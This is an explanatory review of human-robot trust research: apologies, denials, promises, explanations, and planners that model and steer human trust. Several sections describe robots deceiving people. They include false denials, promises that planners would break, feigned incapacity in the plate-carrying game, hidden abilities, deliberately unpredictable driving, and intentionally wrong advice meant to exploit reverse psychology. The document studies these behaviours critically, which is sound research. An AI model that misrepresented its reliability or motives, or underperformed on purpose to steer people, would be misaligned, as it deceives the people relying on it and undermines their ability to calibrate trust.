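They argued that people weigh evidence about competence and integrity in opposite ways. People take one success as strong evidence of competence, because an incompetent person could hardly have managed it, while a competent person can fail on a bad day. But they take one dishonest act as strong evidence of low integrity, because they assume that honest people never cheat and that dishonest people often behave well.

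An apology should repair trust better than a denial after a failure of competence, because it signals improvement even though it admits guilt, but a denial should work better after an accusation of dishonesty, because it rejects guilt.

To test this, Kim and colleagues showed 200 students a video of a tax accountant's job interview. The recruiter had heard that the applicant once understated a client's income, either deliberately or because she didn't know the tax rules. She either apologized and said it wouldn't happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics. The apology generally restored more trust after the accusation of ignorance, and the denial restored more after the accusation of dishonesty. The pattern appeared in ratings of her integrity and in decisions about hiring her and giving her responsibility, but not in ratings of her competence.

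In a second study, 444 students also learned what an official investigation had found. When it found the applicant guilty, students generally trusted her less if she had denied the accusation than if she had apologized. But when the wrongdoing was deliberate, the false denial made almost no difference on most measures. Kim and colleagues warn that such weak penalties may encourage guilty people to lie. A planner that learned its trust dynamics model from data like these would have the same incentive.

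Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019), in *I Don’t Believe You*, tried the same combinations with a robot. Each of 82 people played a tablet game against a small humanoid robot, which promised not to use a power-up that would freeze their spaceship for 15 seconds. In the third round it used the power-up anyway. It then either exclaimed that it had hit the wrong button or celebrated, and after the round it either apologized or denied having pressed the button. In the next round, participants could freeze the robot's spaceship in return, although another power-up would usually earn them more points. Afterwards, they rated their trust in the robot from 1 to 7:

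| How the robot responded | Froze the robot at the first chance | Trust rating |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong button, then apology | 14.3% | 3.54 |
| Wrong button, then denial | 28.6% | 2.73 |
| Celebration, then apology | 30.0% | 2.88 |
| Celebration, then denial | 60.0% | – |

The dash marks a rating that isn't given in the paper's text. It was higher than the 2.88 for an apology after celebrating, but the difference wasn't significant.

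The trust ratings agree with the results of Kim and colleagues, but the retaliation results don't. Participants retaliated most when the robot followed a deliberate act with a denial. One likely reason is that the tax accountant denied a rumor, while the robot denied something the participants had just experienced.

The robot behaved well afterwards in every group and chose the other power-up in round 8. In the participants' later choices, the difference between the accidental and deliberate versions had disappeared. Because the robot's act was identical in every group, the difference in trust ratings came from what it said about the act. Participants trusted the robot most when it called the act a mistake and apologized, although the researchers had programmed it to break the promise. Sebo and colleagues warn that a robot could mislead people by presenting a failure of integrity as a failure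 of competence.

### Apologies without new evidence

An apology can restore trust even when the person has seen no improvement. Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, had 30 people do two construction tasks with a four-legged robot that carried an arm and a small screen. In one task it delivered foam bricks for a wall, and in the other it counted the bricks left in storage. The robot succeeded once and failed once at each task, following a script. It then showed a sad face, apologized and asked for a second chance. Participants filled in a 14-question trust scale after each event:

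| Moment | Delivering bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After the success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After the failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After a pause to reflect | 65.2 | 61.0 |

After the apology, participants regained 44% of the trust they had lost in the delivery task and 38% in the counting task. The robot attempted nothing between the failure and the new rating, so its reliability hadn't changed and participants had no new evidence about it.

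Most of the recovery was in ratings of how friendly and communicative the robot was. In the delivery task, these ratings returned to the high 70s. Ratings of competence and consistency, which had been in the 70s after the success, recovered only to the low 60s. The overall score may therefore exaggerate how much the apology changed people's estimates of success.

Naderi and colleagues didn't include a group that received no apology. Trust might have recovered somewhat without one, or participants might have guessed that the apology was meant to raise their answers. The figures of 44% and 38% are therefore upper estimates of the apology's effect only if trust would not have fallen further without it.

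The timing of an apology may also matter. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015) tested this in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, using an on-screen office evacuation. A robot led people to a meeting room, usually by a needlessly long route, and then offered to guide them out during a fire. In the emergency, 71% of those it had led directly followed it, compared with 24% of those it had led the long way without trying to repair trust.

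An apology or promise right after the bad guidance didn't significantly increase how often people followed the robot. When the robot gave the same kinds of message during the emergency, people followed it about as often as they followed the robot that had made no mistake. The robot pointed to the same usable exit in every group, so its later performance did not depend on what it said.

The difference between the early and late versions was significant for the promise (p = 0.003) but not for the apology (p = 0.089). The promise's wording also changed with its timing, from "next time" in the early version to "this time" in the late one. Robinette and colleagues suggest that a promise about a decision people are facing may seem more definite.

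The comparison with silence is less reliable. The researchers started with 450 people and excluded the 29% who failed a check on whether they remembered the robot's message, leaving 319. Only the groups that received a message took this check, so they probably ended up with more attentive people than the groups that received none.

Another successful message was "This exit is closer." The robot's exit was about as far away as the marked one, so this wasn't necessarily true, but participants didn't check. A message can therefore look like evidence and increase reliance without being accurate.

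### Explanations and corrections

A true explanation can help people understand what otherwise looks like a failure. *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a firefighting game in which a robot teammate refused a request for help because it was leading someone out of the building, which the players couldn't see. Half of the 38 players read only "I'm busy", and the other half read that the robot first had to help someone evacuate. The robot returned after 30 seconds and behaved identically in both groups.

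Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 during the game:

| Moment | "I'm busy" | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| Right after the refusal | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| End of the game | 6.21 | 7.89 |

The explanation didn't prevent the initial drop in trust. But players who received it regained nearly all of the lost trust, while those who read "I'm busy" regained about half. The difference at the end was significant (p = 0.026), although the robot was equally reliable in both groups.

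In this case the explanation was true and concerned the robot's intentions, so it gave players a reason not to treat the refusal as evidence that the robot would abandon them without cause. Trust recovered more with the explanation even though later performance was the same, but players also had better information about why the robot had refused.

A separate questionnaire gives weaker support. Trust fell by 6.35 points with "I'm busy" and by 5.79 with the explanation. Only the first drop was statistically significant, but the two are almost the same size, so this does not show that the explanation helped. "I'm busy" is also rather curt, so some of the difference during the game may be due to its tone.

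A robot can also acknowledge a failure or correct it. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people solve six puzzles with a robot arm that failed in the second, fourth and sixth. It froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or failed to grip a piece and carried on as if holding it.

After a failure, the robot said nothing, gave a vague apology saying that something might have gone wrong, or apologized and named the problem. When it named a gripping or placement error, it also fixed the mistake. With the vague apology, it instead asked the person to make any repairs.

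After gripping and placement errors, both kinds of acknowledgement led to significantly higher trust than silence. Naming and fixing the error didn't raise trust significantly more than the vague message. After the robot froze, neither kind of acknowledgement made a significant difference, perhaps because many people saw the pause as processing time.

The robot's failure rate was the same throughout, because the researchers had scripted every failure. But higher trust in a robot that acknowledges its errors isn't necessarily inflated. If a robot can detect its own mistakes, people can leave it unattended with less risk that an error will go unnoticed. In the experiment the awareness was scripted too, so participants inferred an ability the robot didn't have. The robot also apologized whenever it acknowledged an error, so the experiment can't separate the effect of awareness from that of the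 apology.

A correction is useful evidence only if the person also knows how often the robot misses its errors. A robot that fixes every dropped piece it notices may look very dependable if the person never learns about the ones it missed.

### Repeated failures

Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan ran the largest experiment on repeated trust repair. According to Innovation Toronto, 240 people worked with a robot co-worker that made mistakes and responded to them with apologies, denials, explanations or promises. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), Esterwood's summary of this research, reports that after three failures none of these strategies had fully restored people's view of the robot's ability or integrity.

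It may be right for trust to recover only partly. Someone who has watched a robot fail three times has good reason to think it less reliable than they did at first. If their trust recovered fully without the robot improving, it would often be inflated. In a University of Michigan release, Esterwood advises that robots master a task before trying to repair trust in their ability to do it.

Other results are less consistent. In a smaller experiment that Esterwood also summarizes, repairs had a significant effect on trust only after the second failure. According to the abstract in the research archive CPS-VO, the experiment had 100 participants, and the effect of promises depended more on people's attitudes than the effects of the other repairs did. Naderi and colleagues found that 90% of their participants would give the robot another chance after one failure, but only 63% after two, despite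 an apology each time.

Tabatabaei and colleagues, in contrast, found no significant change in trust between the second and third failures. They write in their abstract that a mixture of failures reduced trust more than repeats of the same failure, but that difference wasn't significant either (p = 0.36). The failures did no damage and the robot completed puzzles between them, so people may have had less reason to lose trust in it.

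### Why a broken promise can be worse than silence

A robot's promise to improve can increase trust after a failure, but it can also make a second failure more damaging to trust. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite an experiment by Karli and colleagues in which a promise increased trust more than an explanation did. They also cite one by Nesset and colleagues in which a second failure reduced trust more sharply when the robot had promised to improve after the first than when it had not responded at all.

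A sharper fall doesn't necessarily leave trust at a lower level. Suppose a person thinks that a robot either has fixed its fault and will succeed 95% of the time, or hasn't and will succeed 50% of the time. If the robot says nothing, the person gives a 30% chance that it has fixed the fault. If it promises to do better, the person gives a 50% chance. After another failure, Bayes' rule gives these estimates of its reliability:

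| What the robot said | Before the second failure | After it | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.5% | 51.8% | 11.7 points |
| A promise | 72.5% | 54.1% | 18.4 points |

The person's estimate falls further after a promise than after silence, because the promise raised their expectations, but it still ends up slightly higher. If the failure is only evidence about competence, it can't reverse that order, because it reduces the odds of a successful repair by the same factor in both cases.

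Trust ends up lower than after silence only if the person also learns something from the promise being false. They may conclude that the robot says whatever is useful, and stop believing its status reports or suspect that it hides other failures. The failure of competence has then become a failure of integrity, which is harder to undo by the reasoning of Kim and colleagues.

The experiment by Sebo and colleagues supports this explanation. On average, participants rated their agreement that the robot had lied at 5.56 out of 7. Even when the robot apologized and said it had pressed the wrong button, the average was 5.05. Participants who agreed more strongly also trusted the robot less, although this correlation doesn't prove that the perceived lie lowered their trust.

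Silence isn't generally a safe choice after a failure. In research on people, Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007) argued in *Silence Speaks Volumes* that saying nothing neither answers an accusation of dishonesty nor offers improvement after a failure of competence, and two laboratory studies supported them. A kept promise may well be better than silence. A robot that can't keep its promise would do better to acknowledge the failure and say how likely it is to happen again.

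### Messages for a delivery robot

A planner needs a model of how trust changes before it can choose among these messages. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025) fitted one to data from an online task.

Participants played hospital workers delivering medicine to patients' rooms. In each of 60 rounds, they either sent a robot to make the delivery on its own or steered it themselves. They also counted colored shapes, which stood in for medicine. A successful autonomous delivery earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and steering the robot earned 30. The robot succeeded in 75% of its autonomous deliveries throughout.

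After a failure, an administrator reported the error and the robot gave one of four kinds of message:

- A short explanation said, for example, that the robot had mixed up the room numbers.
- A long explanation might blame a smudged camera and add that a staff member had cleaned it.
- An apology came with a promise that the mistake wouldn't happen again.
- A denial blamed incorrect room information or said that nobody had been there to receive the delivery.

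The model has two hidden levels of trust, high and low. People with high trust sent the robot alone in every delivery to a single room and in 91% of deliveries to several rooms. With low trust, the figures were 51% and 46%. The chance of moving between the two levels depends on the outcome and the message:

| What just happened | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 1.00 | 0.21 |
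| Failure, denial | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Failure, short explanation | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| Failure, long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Failure, apology and promise | 0.67 | 0.04 |

Denial was best at preserving high trust, while a long explanation was best at restoring low trust. The best message for raising trust therefore depends on *b*, the robot's estimate of the probability that trust was high before the failure. The probability of high trust at the next delivery is 0.88*b* after a denial and 0.74*b* + 0.10(1 − *b*) after a long explanation. The two are equal when *b* is about 0.42. A planner that maximized only trust would deny the mistake when *b* is above that value and give the long explanation when it is below.

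Mangalindan and colleagues say that a robot should use denial only when it is true. But their fitted model does not represent whether a denial is true, so a planner would follow this advice only if the designer removed false denials from its options.

A planner that maximized points in this task would choose differently, because sending the robot alone earns an average of 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points, compared with 30 for steering it. Autonomous delivery scores higher on average only if the robot's reliability is above about 87%. At 75% reliability, higher trust lowers the team's score because people send the robot alone more often.

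For the next delivery, the planner would therefore choose the message that leaves the least trust, which is the short explanation when *b* is below 0.2 and the apology with a promise when *b* is above 0.2. If half the deliveries went to a single room and the robot always denied its mistakes, trust would be high about 53% of the time in the long run, and the team would average 17.1 points per delivery. If the robot always apologized and promised instead, trust would be high about 41% of the time, and the team would average 18.2. Both averages are much lower than if a person steered every delivery.

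If the robot succeeded 95% of the time, autonomous delivery would be worth 42.5 points, and the planner would again deny its mistakes when trust was probably high. As in the earlier wine-glass calculations, whether higher trust increases the planner's reward depends on the value of letting the robot act.

The fitted probabilities come from 16 people and are too uncertain to guide a real robot. If those people sent the robot alone in about 70% of rounds and saw the four messages equally often, each message followed only about 40 failures. Mangalindan and colleagues report no uncertainty for the probabilities, and small differences, such as 0.88 versus 0.83, could easily be due to chance. They also didn't test a robot that said nothing, so the model can't be used to tell whether any message was better than silence.

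The experiment also leaves out broken promises. Every round introduced a robot with a different name, so participants never saw the same named robot promise to improve and then fail. Yet the apology and one version of the long explanation said that the mistake wouldn't happen again. In the fitted model, the messages changed trust even though the fleet's failure rate stayed at 25%.

### What a planner does with a free promise

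A hypothetical version of the delivery task shows how this omission affects a planner. After a failure, the robot can say nothing or promise that the next delivery will succeed. The promise carries no penalty, and its only modeled effect is to raise the probability that the person sends the robot alone from 0.7 to 0.8.

If *r* is the robot's reliability, sending it alone is worth 150*r* − 130 points more than steering it. The promise is therefore worth

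0.1 × (150*r* − 130).

The planner makes the promise whenever *r* is above 87%. A robot that is 90% reliable gains 0.5 points by promising, although it will break one in ten of the promises it gets the chance to keep. It makes the same promise after every failure because the model has no record of earlier promises, so the fifth works as well as the first.

To include the damage from broken promises, the designer has to add a promise to the state, so that the model can treat a failure after a promise differently from any other failure. Suppose a broken promise makes the person 30 percentage points less likely to send the robot alone in each of the next ten deliveries, compared with an ordinary failure. Leaving out discounting and the ordinary effects of success and failure on trust, the promise is now worth

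(150*r* − 130) × [0.1 − 0.8 × (1 − *r*) × 10 × 0.3].

The second term in the brackets is the chance that the person sends the robot and it fails, multiplied by the number of later deliveries that the person no longer entrusts to it. This changes the planner's choice:

| Reliability | Value of the promise without later damage | Value with later damage |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | −1.75 | 8.75 |
| 90% | 0.50 | −0.70 |
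| 95% | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| 98% | 1.70 | 0.88 |

Robots that are 90% or 95% reliable stop promising, because the small gain at the next delivery isn't worth the risk of losing trust afterwards. Among robots that the person should send alone, only those more than about 96% reliable still make the promise. The risk of losing trust makes the planner more careful about what the robot says, even though honesty isn't part of the reward.

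But the 75% reliable robot starts making promises. The team earns more when people don't send this robot alone, and a broken promise makes them less likely to send it alone. If the person accepts the promise often enough, the robot will probably have to break it, and the planner treats the resulting distrust as a benefit. The table-clearing robot benefits from failing on purpose in a similar way.

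Loss of trust therefore doesn't reliably penalize dishonesty, because it raises the payoff when the robot is unreliable. A separate penalty for each broken promise would work if it were large enough. For the 75% reliable robot, the person accepts and the robot fails in 0.8 × 0.25 = 20% of cases, so the penalty would have to exceed about 44 points to outweigh the 8.75-point gain.

Even then, a planner that can choose its tasks could keep its promises by attempting only easy deliveries afterward. Kept promises would be evidence that the robot can do easy deliveries, but people could still trust it too much if they took them as evidence that it had fixed its problem with hard ones.

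## Robots whose goals differ from the human's

The robots in the earlier sections mislead people only when doing so raises a payoff that both sides share. But many robots will have goals that conflict with those of the people around them. For example, a self-driving car trying to merge benefits when another driver slows down, but that driver loses time.

Adding the person's payoff to the robot's shows whether conflicting goals cause a manipulation. The conflict is the cause if misleading the person no longer increases the combined payoff. If it still does, as with the wine glass, the manipulation has another cause, for example how people act on accurate beliefs.

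### Success by whose standard

Different goals also make a robot's reliability ambiguous, because it can succeed by its own standard but fail by the person's. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on how this affects trust. Participants searched 40 sites in a simulated town for gunmen. At each site, an automated adviser recommended either going straight in or first sending an armored robot, which protected the participant's health but took about 15 seconds. Participants decided for themselves how to weigh health against time.

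Each participant worked with three versions of the adviser. These are the results for 24 people when the adviser started with no good guess about their priorities:

| Adviser | Average trust (0 to 1) | Recommendations followed, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Learns the person's priorities and adopts them | 0.65 | 35.6 |
| Learns them but keeps its own | 0.45 | 28.7 |
| Never learns them | 0.42 | 28.2 |

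The second adviser used what it learned to predict people's trust and choices, but people trusted it almost no more as a result. In a separate experiment with 30 people, the adviser started with a good estimate of what people generally want, and trust didn't differ significantly between the versions. People therefore seem to have responded to whether the advice suited their goals rather than to personalization itself.

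### The plate-carrying game

*Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Dylan Losey and Dorsa Sadigh, 2019) concerns a robot that knows both its own goal and the human's, while the human has to infer the robot's goal from its actions. Losey and Sadigh define a trusting human as one who assumes that the robot's actions aren't meant to influence them. This is trust in the robot's motives, which a person can have even if they think the robot isn't very capable.

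In the paper's example, a human and a robot set a table in two rounds. Only one of them can carry plates in each round, up to a maximum of two. Each gets 1 point for every plate on the table at the end. For carrying *n* plates in a round, the robot loses 0.2*n*² points and the human loses 0.25*n*². The human doesn't know the robot's coefficient of 0.2.

Call that figure *c*. In one round, a robot gains 2 − 4*c* by carrying two plates and 1 − *c* by carrying one, so two plates are better only if *c* is below 1/3. A trusting human who sees the robot bring a single plate concludes that *c* must be at least 1/3. The human then takes over:

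| | Robot carries everything | Robot brings one plate first |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's plates in each round | 2, 2 | 1, 0 |
| Human's plates in each round | 0, 0 | 0, 2 |
| Robot's payoff | 4 − 1.6 = 2.4 | 3 − 0.2 = 2.8 |
| Human's payoff | 4 | 3 − 1 = 2 |

The robot gains 0.4 points and the human loses 2.

The trick works even on a human who starts out confident that carrying is easy for the robot. In one version, the human's initial belief is a Boltzmann distribution that gives the highest probability to low effort costs. With the published setting, the human starts out about 96% sure that *c* is below 1/3. The human drops that belief when the robot brings only one plate, because a trusting human thinks that no robot with such a low cost would bring so few. Their average estimate of *c* rises to 0.43, more than twice its true value.

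A rational human, who knows that the robot may be trying to influence them, is harder to fool. If bringing one plate first worked, any robot with a *c* above 1/7 would earn more by doing it, so a single plate is weak evidence that *c* is high. Under the Boltzmann distribution, this human would still think there is only about a 15% chance that *c* is above 1/3 and would not take over, so the robot does best by carrying everything.

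But rationality doesn't always protect the human. If they initially consider every value of *c* from 0 to 1.5 equally likely, a single plate leaves them about 78% sure that *c* is above 1/3, so they take over, and the payoffs are again 2.8 and 2. As in Bayesian persuasion, the human can be misled even when they know that the robot has a motive to mislead. To avoid this, they also need a good initial idea of what the robot can do.

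The conflict over who carries the plates causes this manipulation. The two payoffs add up to 6.4 when the robot carries everything and to 4.8 when it uses the trick, so a robot that maximized the sum would carry all four plates. It would do so even if it weighted the human's payoff only slightly more than a fifth as much as its own.

The robot benefits here from looking less capable than it is. It exploits the human's trust in its motives to lower their estimate of what it can do, which is the opposite of inflating trust.

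*Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) describes a taxonomy that classifies robot deception partly by whether the robot or the deceived person benefits. The plate trick benefits only the robot, while the table-clearing robot's staged failures also benefit the person, at least until the table is clear.

### Misleading actions that help both sides

A human and a robot can have different goals without either one losing. In a simulation by Losey and Sadigh, a human and a robot push a table toward a target. Both lose points if the table ends up far from the target, and each loses points for their own effort. The robot's effort penalty averages 5 and the human's averages 1, but the human initially believes the robot's is only about 0.1. The human therefore expects the robot to push hard, though it has no reason to.

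A robot that planned for a trusting human started by pulling the table the wrong way. The human decided that the robot wasn't going to help and did the work. Both the robot and the human did better by their own objectives than when the robot always pushed gently toward the target. The robot used more effort in total, but the table ended up closer to the target.

The pull falsely suggests that the robot doesn't care about the target, but it also raises the human's estimate of the robot's effort cost from about 0.1 toward the true value of 5. Losey and Sadigh deliberately started the simulated humans with an estimate that was far too low, which gave the robot a harmful error to correct. In the plate game, the human correctly believed at first that the robot could easily carry two plates, and the robot misled them into believing it couldn't.

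The benefit also depends on the human learning from the pull. When the simulated humans didn't learn, the robot wasted its effort and could do worse than one that simply pushed toward the target.

A robot's best policy can be to hide an ability even when its goals are identical to the human's. In *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?*, Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey (2023) consider a person and a robot arm that share a reward for building a tower of blocks. A capable arm can reach every block, while a "confused" arm can reach only the small blocks nearby, and the person doesn't know which kind they have. They prove that both kinds of arm should sometimes build the same small tower, so the person learns nothing about the arm's ability.

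Hiding its ability is more likely to be best for the robot when the task is short or the person learns slowly, because revealing the ability takes effort and the person has little time to use the information. In studies with 43 people, participants earned more in short interactions with robots that hid their ability, and rated them about as highly as transparent ones. The capable arm holds back, as the plate-carrying robot does, but here the person also benefits.

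### The pendulum study

Losey and Sadigh also ran an experiment with 10 volunteers, who used a keyboard to balance a simulated pendulum on a moving cart. A virtual robot pushed the cart too. In five trials it helped throughout, and in another five it unbalanced the pendulum at the start.

The person and the robot shared the goal of keeping the pendulum upright, but the robot's reward also included the person's involvement. Losey and Sadigh have in mind uses such as rehabilitation, where a patient may let the robot do too much.

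When the robot unbalanced the pendulum, participants spent more time controlling the cart and the pendulum spent less time upright. Both differences were statistically significant. Participants were also less convinced that the robot's goal was to keep the pendulum upright, scoring this an average of 3.45 out of 7, compared with 5.60 for the helpful robot. They still felt they understood the two robots about equally well (5.05 and 5.45).

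One of the two statements in the goal score was that the robot had a different objective from the participant's. This was true, because the robot also had a reward for involvement, so part of the drop in the score reflects a correct belief. The extra effort is weak evidence that false beliefs changed what people did, since a falling pendulum needs more correction whatever people believe about the robot.

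The study shows that a robot can get people to do more by performing worse. It doesn't show how their trust changed, because the questionnaire didn't cover trust or how often they expected the robot to succeed.

### Drivers who learn to ignore the car

A robot that steers people's behavior may lose its influence once they get to know it. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) defines a robot's policy as influential if it makes the person behave differently and earns the robot more reward than its original policy, regardless of the person's own payoff.

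The first experiment tested a common type of planner that assumes people always respond in the same way. A simulated self-driving car earned more reward the slower the human drove, while the human earned points for making progress. Both lost points for a collision. Over 36 encounters, 45 people online and 10 people using a steering wheel gradually stopped yielding to the car or found ways around it. The exception was the online roundabout, where people had rarely yielded from the start.

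The proposed solution tracks two hidden quantities, the driver's current strategy (such as driving defensively) and the rule by which the driver changes strategy in response to the car. The planner can then account for how cutting in today will affect the driver's response next week.

An earlier version, proposed in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022), gives the robot a bonus for keeping people uncertain about its goals, including whether it is trying to avoid a collision. The bonus depends on entropy, a measure of uncertainty, which is 0.47 when a driver is 90% sure that the car is trying to avoid a collision and reaches its maximum of 1 when the driver is 50% sure. The car loses points for collisions, so the driver is right to believe that it is trying to avoid one, but the bonus gives the car a reason to weaken that belief.

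The 2025 paper includes an experiment in which 11 people repeatedly crossed paths with a drone that used this bonus. The drone switched at random between yielding early and yielding late, and it spent significantly less time backing away from people than a predictable drone did.

In another experiment, 20 people drove alongside a car that used the full planner. It slowed them down more than the older planner did, even when the older planner's actions included random noise. Participants also found it harder to predict. Its reward contained no bonus for uncertainty, but maximizing that reward against drivers who adapt was enough to make it less predictable.

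### Balancing influence against trust

Mun and colleagues designed their lane-merging planner, BAIT (July 2026), to keep this influence while losing less trust. It estimates *φ*, the driver's belief about how the car behaves, which runs from 0 if the driver expects it to push in to 1 if the driver expects it to give way. *H* is the entropy of that belief. The planner minimizes

*β* × influence cost + (1 − *β*) × trust cost,

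where *β* is between 0 and 1 and

influence cost = 0.8(1 − *H*)² + 0.2*φ*²

trust cost = 0.9*H*² + 0.1(1 − *φ*)².

These costs apply only while the cars are close enough to negotiate, and the planner effectively rules out any path that carries too high a risk of a collision or a failed merge. Treating *φ* as the probability that the car will give way, the formulas produce these values:

| Driver's belief that the car will give way | Influence cost | Trust cost |
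|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The trust cost is lowest when the driver is certain that the car will give way, but it is almost as low when the driver is certain that the car will push in. "Trust" in this planner therefore means that the driver finds the car predictable and, to a lesser degree, accommodating, not that the driver believes it is competent. Neither formula compares the driver's belief with what the car will do, so the planner has no direct reward for calibrated trust.

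Drivers learn that a car that minimizes only the trust cost will give way, and they stop letting it in. The adaptive version of BAIT therefore switches between the trust cost and the influence cost from one merge to the next, so that the car stops being accommodating once drivers count on it. It uses the influence cost if fewer than 60% of the last five merges succeeded or if *φ* is above 0.7.

In simulations, drivers covered about the same distance with a predictable but assertive car (about 1,963) as with the accommodating one (about 1,958), but only 1,534 with the car that minimized the influence cost. Mun and colleagues conclude that predictability matters more than what drivers expect the car to do. However, they partly built in that result by programming the simulated drivers to become cautious when uncertain and aggressive after a period of certainty.

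They then had 30 people drive a simulated car through 20 merges with each of three versions. Afterwards, participants rated several statements from 1 to 7, including "I trusted this AV to behave safely during our interactions." These are the median ratings:

| | Trust cost only | Adaptive | Influence cost only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Comfort | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Tension or unease | 3 | 5 | 5 |

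The adaptive car performed about as well as the influence-only car and earned significantly more trust. It also held drivers back significantly more than the trust-only car did. But its median trust rating of 3 was below the middle of the scale, so it only reduced the loss of trust.

The questionnaire included questions about safety, which is closer to trust in the usual sense than the planner's trust cost is. The answers still can't show whether anyone's trust was accurate. All three versions had the same limit on risk, so drivers may have trusted the influence-only car less than it deserved. But Mun and colleagues argue that unpredictable driving narrows safety margins. If so, some of the distrust was justified.

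### Which false belief pays

A robot whose goals conflict with the human's can benefit from looking less capable or less predictable than it is, so inflated trust is only one of several possible outcomes. The robot has an incentive to inflate trust when it gains simply from people using it.

Suppose the maker of the table-clearing robot earns 1 point each time the robot tries to move the wine glass, while the owner receives the full gain or loss from the attempt. If the robot is 60% reliable, false certainty raises the share of attempts the owner allows from 14% to 95%, as in the earlier example. This lowers the owner's payoff by 1.46 points per glass and raises the maker's by 0.81. The maker has a reason to raise trust at every level of reliability, whereas a robot this unreliable had a reason to lower trust when it shared the owner's payoff.

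Distrust can be useful too, since a robot can steer someone who rejects its advice by using reverse psychology.

A planner may be able to steer people in these ways without faking any results. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained a program to make people prefer one of two squares on a screen. The program had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, but it could choose when. It tended to put a reward on the target square when the person was likely to pick that square, and on the other square when the person was unlikely to pick that one. The 157 participants picked the target 70% of the time. The program gave them an unrepresentative sample of real outcomes, as a robot does when it shows people only easy tasks.

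Dezfouli and colleagues used the same method to train a program that steers people toward a fair outcome in a social exchange game. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) likewise applies one planning method to both collaborative and competitive robots. These robots guide people into situations where the people's actions reveal their goals. Someone who notices a robot steering them can't tell from the method alone whose goal the robot serves.

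## Rewarding trust and rewarding accuracy

Designers can change how a planner affects trust by adding a term to its reward. Some researchers added a bonus for gaining trust because a simulated robot had deliberately given bad advice to people who distrusted it. Others added a reward for bringing the person's beliefs close to the truth.

### Advice the robot wants people to reject

Guo and colleagues simulated a human and a robot searching 15 sites in a town for threats. The robot scans each site first and advises the human whether to put on protective gear. The gear takes time to put on, but a human who meets a threat without it gets hurt. With the published weights for health and time, the costs are:

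| | Human wears gear | Human goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Threat at the site | 61 | 110 |
| No threat | 50 | 6 |

The robot's advice counts as a success if it matches what the team finds, for example if the robot recommended gear and there was a threat. Trust then follows the Beta model, with a weight of 10 for a success and 20 for a failure.

The human follows the robot's advice with a probability equal to their trust. Guo and colleagues compared two models of what the human does when they don't follow it. In the disuse model, the human ignores the robot and relies on an intelligence report from before the mission. If the report gives a 30% chance of a threat, they wear the gear 30% of the time. In the reverse-psychology model, the human does the opposite of what the robot recommends. Guo and colleagues base this model on research about interactions between people and give no evidence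 that people treat robots this way.

Suppose trust is 1/3 and the robot estimates a 6% chance of a threat. The average cost is then 12.2 without gear and 50.7 with it. If the robot honestly recommends no gear, a reverse-psychology human puts gear on two times out of three, and the average cost is 37.9. If the robot recommends gear, the same human leaves it off two times out of three, and the average cost falls to 25.0.

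The bad advice also has a 94% chance of looking wrong afterwards. If trust started at 50/150, such a failure lowers it to 50/170, or 0.29, so the trick is more likely to work at the next site. A human with no trust is as easy to steer as one with complete trust, so the planner lowers low trust and raises high trust. Because failures count twice as much as successes, it lowers trust even from slightly above 0.5, except at the last site, where later trust no longer matters.

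The human is right to distrust the robot's advice, which is usually wrong, but trusts the robot less than its potential accuracy would justify. Threat probabilities in the simulation are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so an honest robot with a perfect estimate of each probability would be right about 75% of the time.

A planner that assumes the disuse model doesn't give bad advice, because a human who ignores the robot won't react to it.

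### A bonus for gaining trust

Guo and colleagues' solution is to add a bonus whenever the robot's advice turns out to be right, which in their model is when trust rises. At site *k* the bonus is

80 / (1 + *e*^(0.5*k*)).

The bonus is worth 30.2 points at the first site, 6.1 at the fifth and 0.04 at the fifteenth. This decline is meant to make the robot build trust early and concentrate on the task later. At the last site the bonus is too small to matter, and the robot goes back to reverse psychology if trust is low.

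The researchers ran each version of the simulation 10,000 times. These are the results for an initial trust of 0.33 and a robot with an accurate sensor. Payoffs are negative because they are costs, and they leave out the bonus itself:

| Planner assumes | Human actually follows | Payoff and final trust, no bonus | Payoff and final trust, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse psychology | Reverse psychology | −768, 0.22 | −833, 0.35 |
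| Reverse psychology | Disuse | −809, 0.22 | −763, 0.35 |
| Disuse | Reverse psychology | −878, 0.48 | −877, 0.48 |
| Disuse | Disuse | −711, 0.48 | −713, 0.48 |

When the planner is right to expect reverse psychology, the bonus lowers the payoff by 65 points, or about 8%. Final trust is 0.35 instead of 0.22, so the bonus stops trust from falling but hardly raises it above where it began. When the planner is wrong and people simply ignore advice they distrust, the bonus raises the payoff by 46 points, because it discourages the planner from trying reverse psychology, which doesn't work on them. If trust starts at 0.67 and the planner is right to expect reverse psychology, the bonus only changes the payoff from −798 to −801 and final trust from 0.60 to 0.63.

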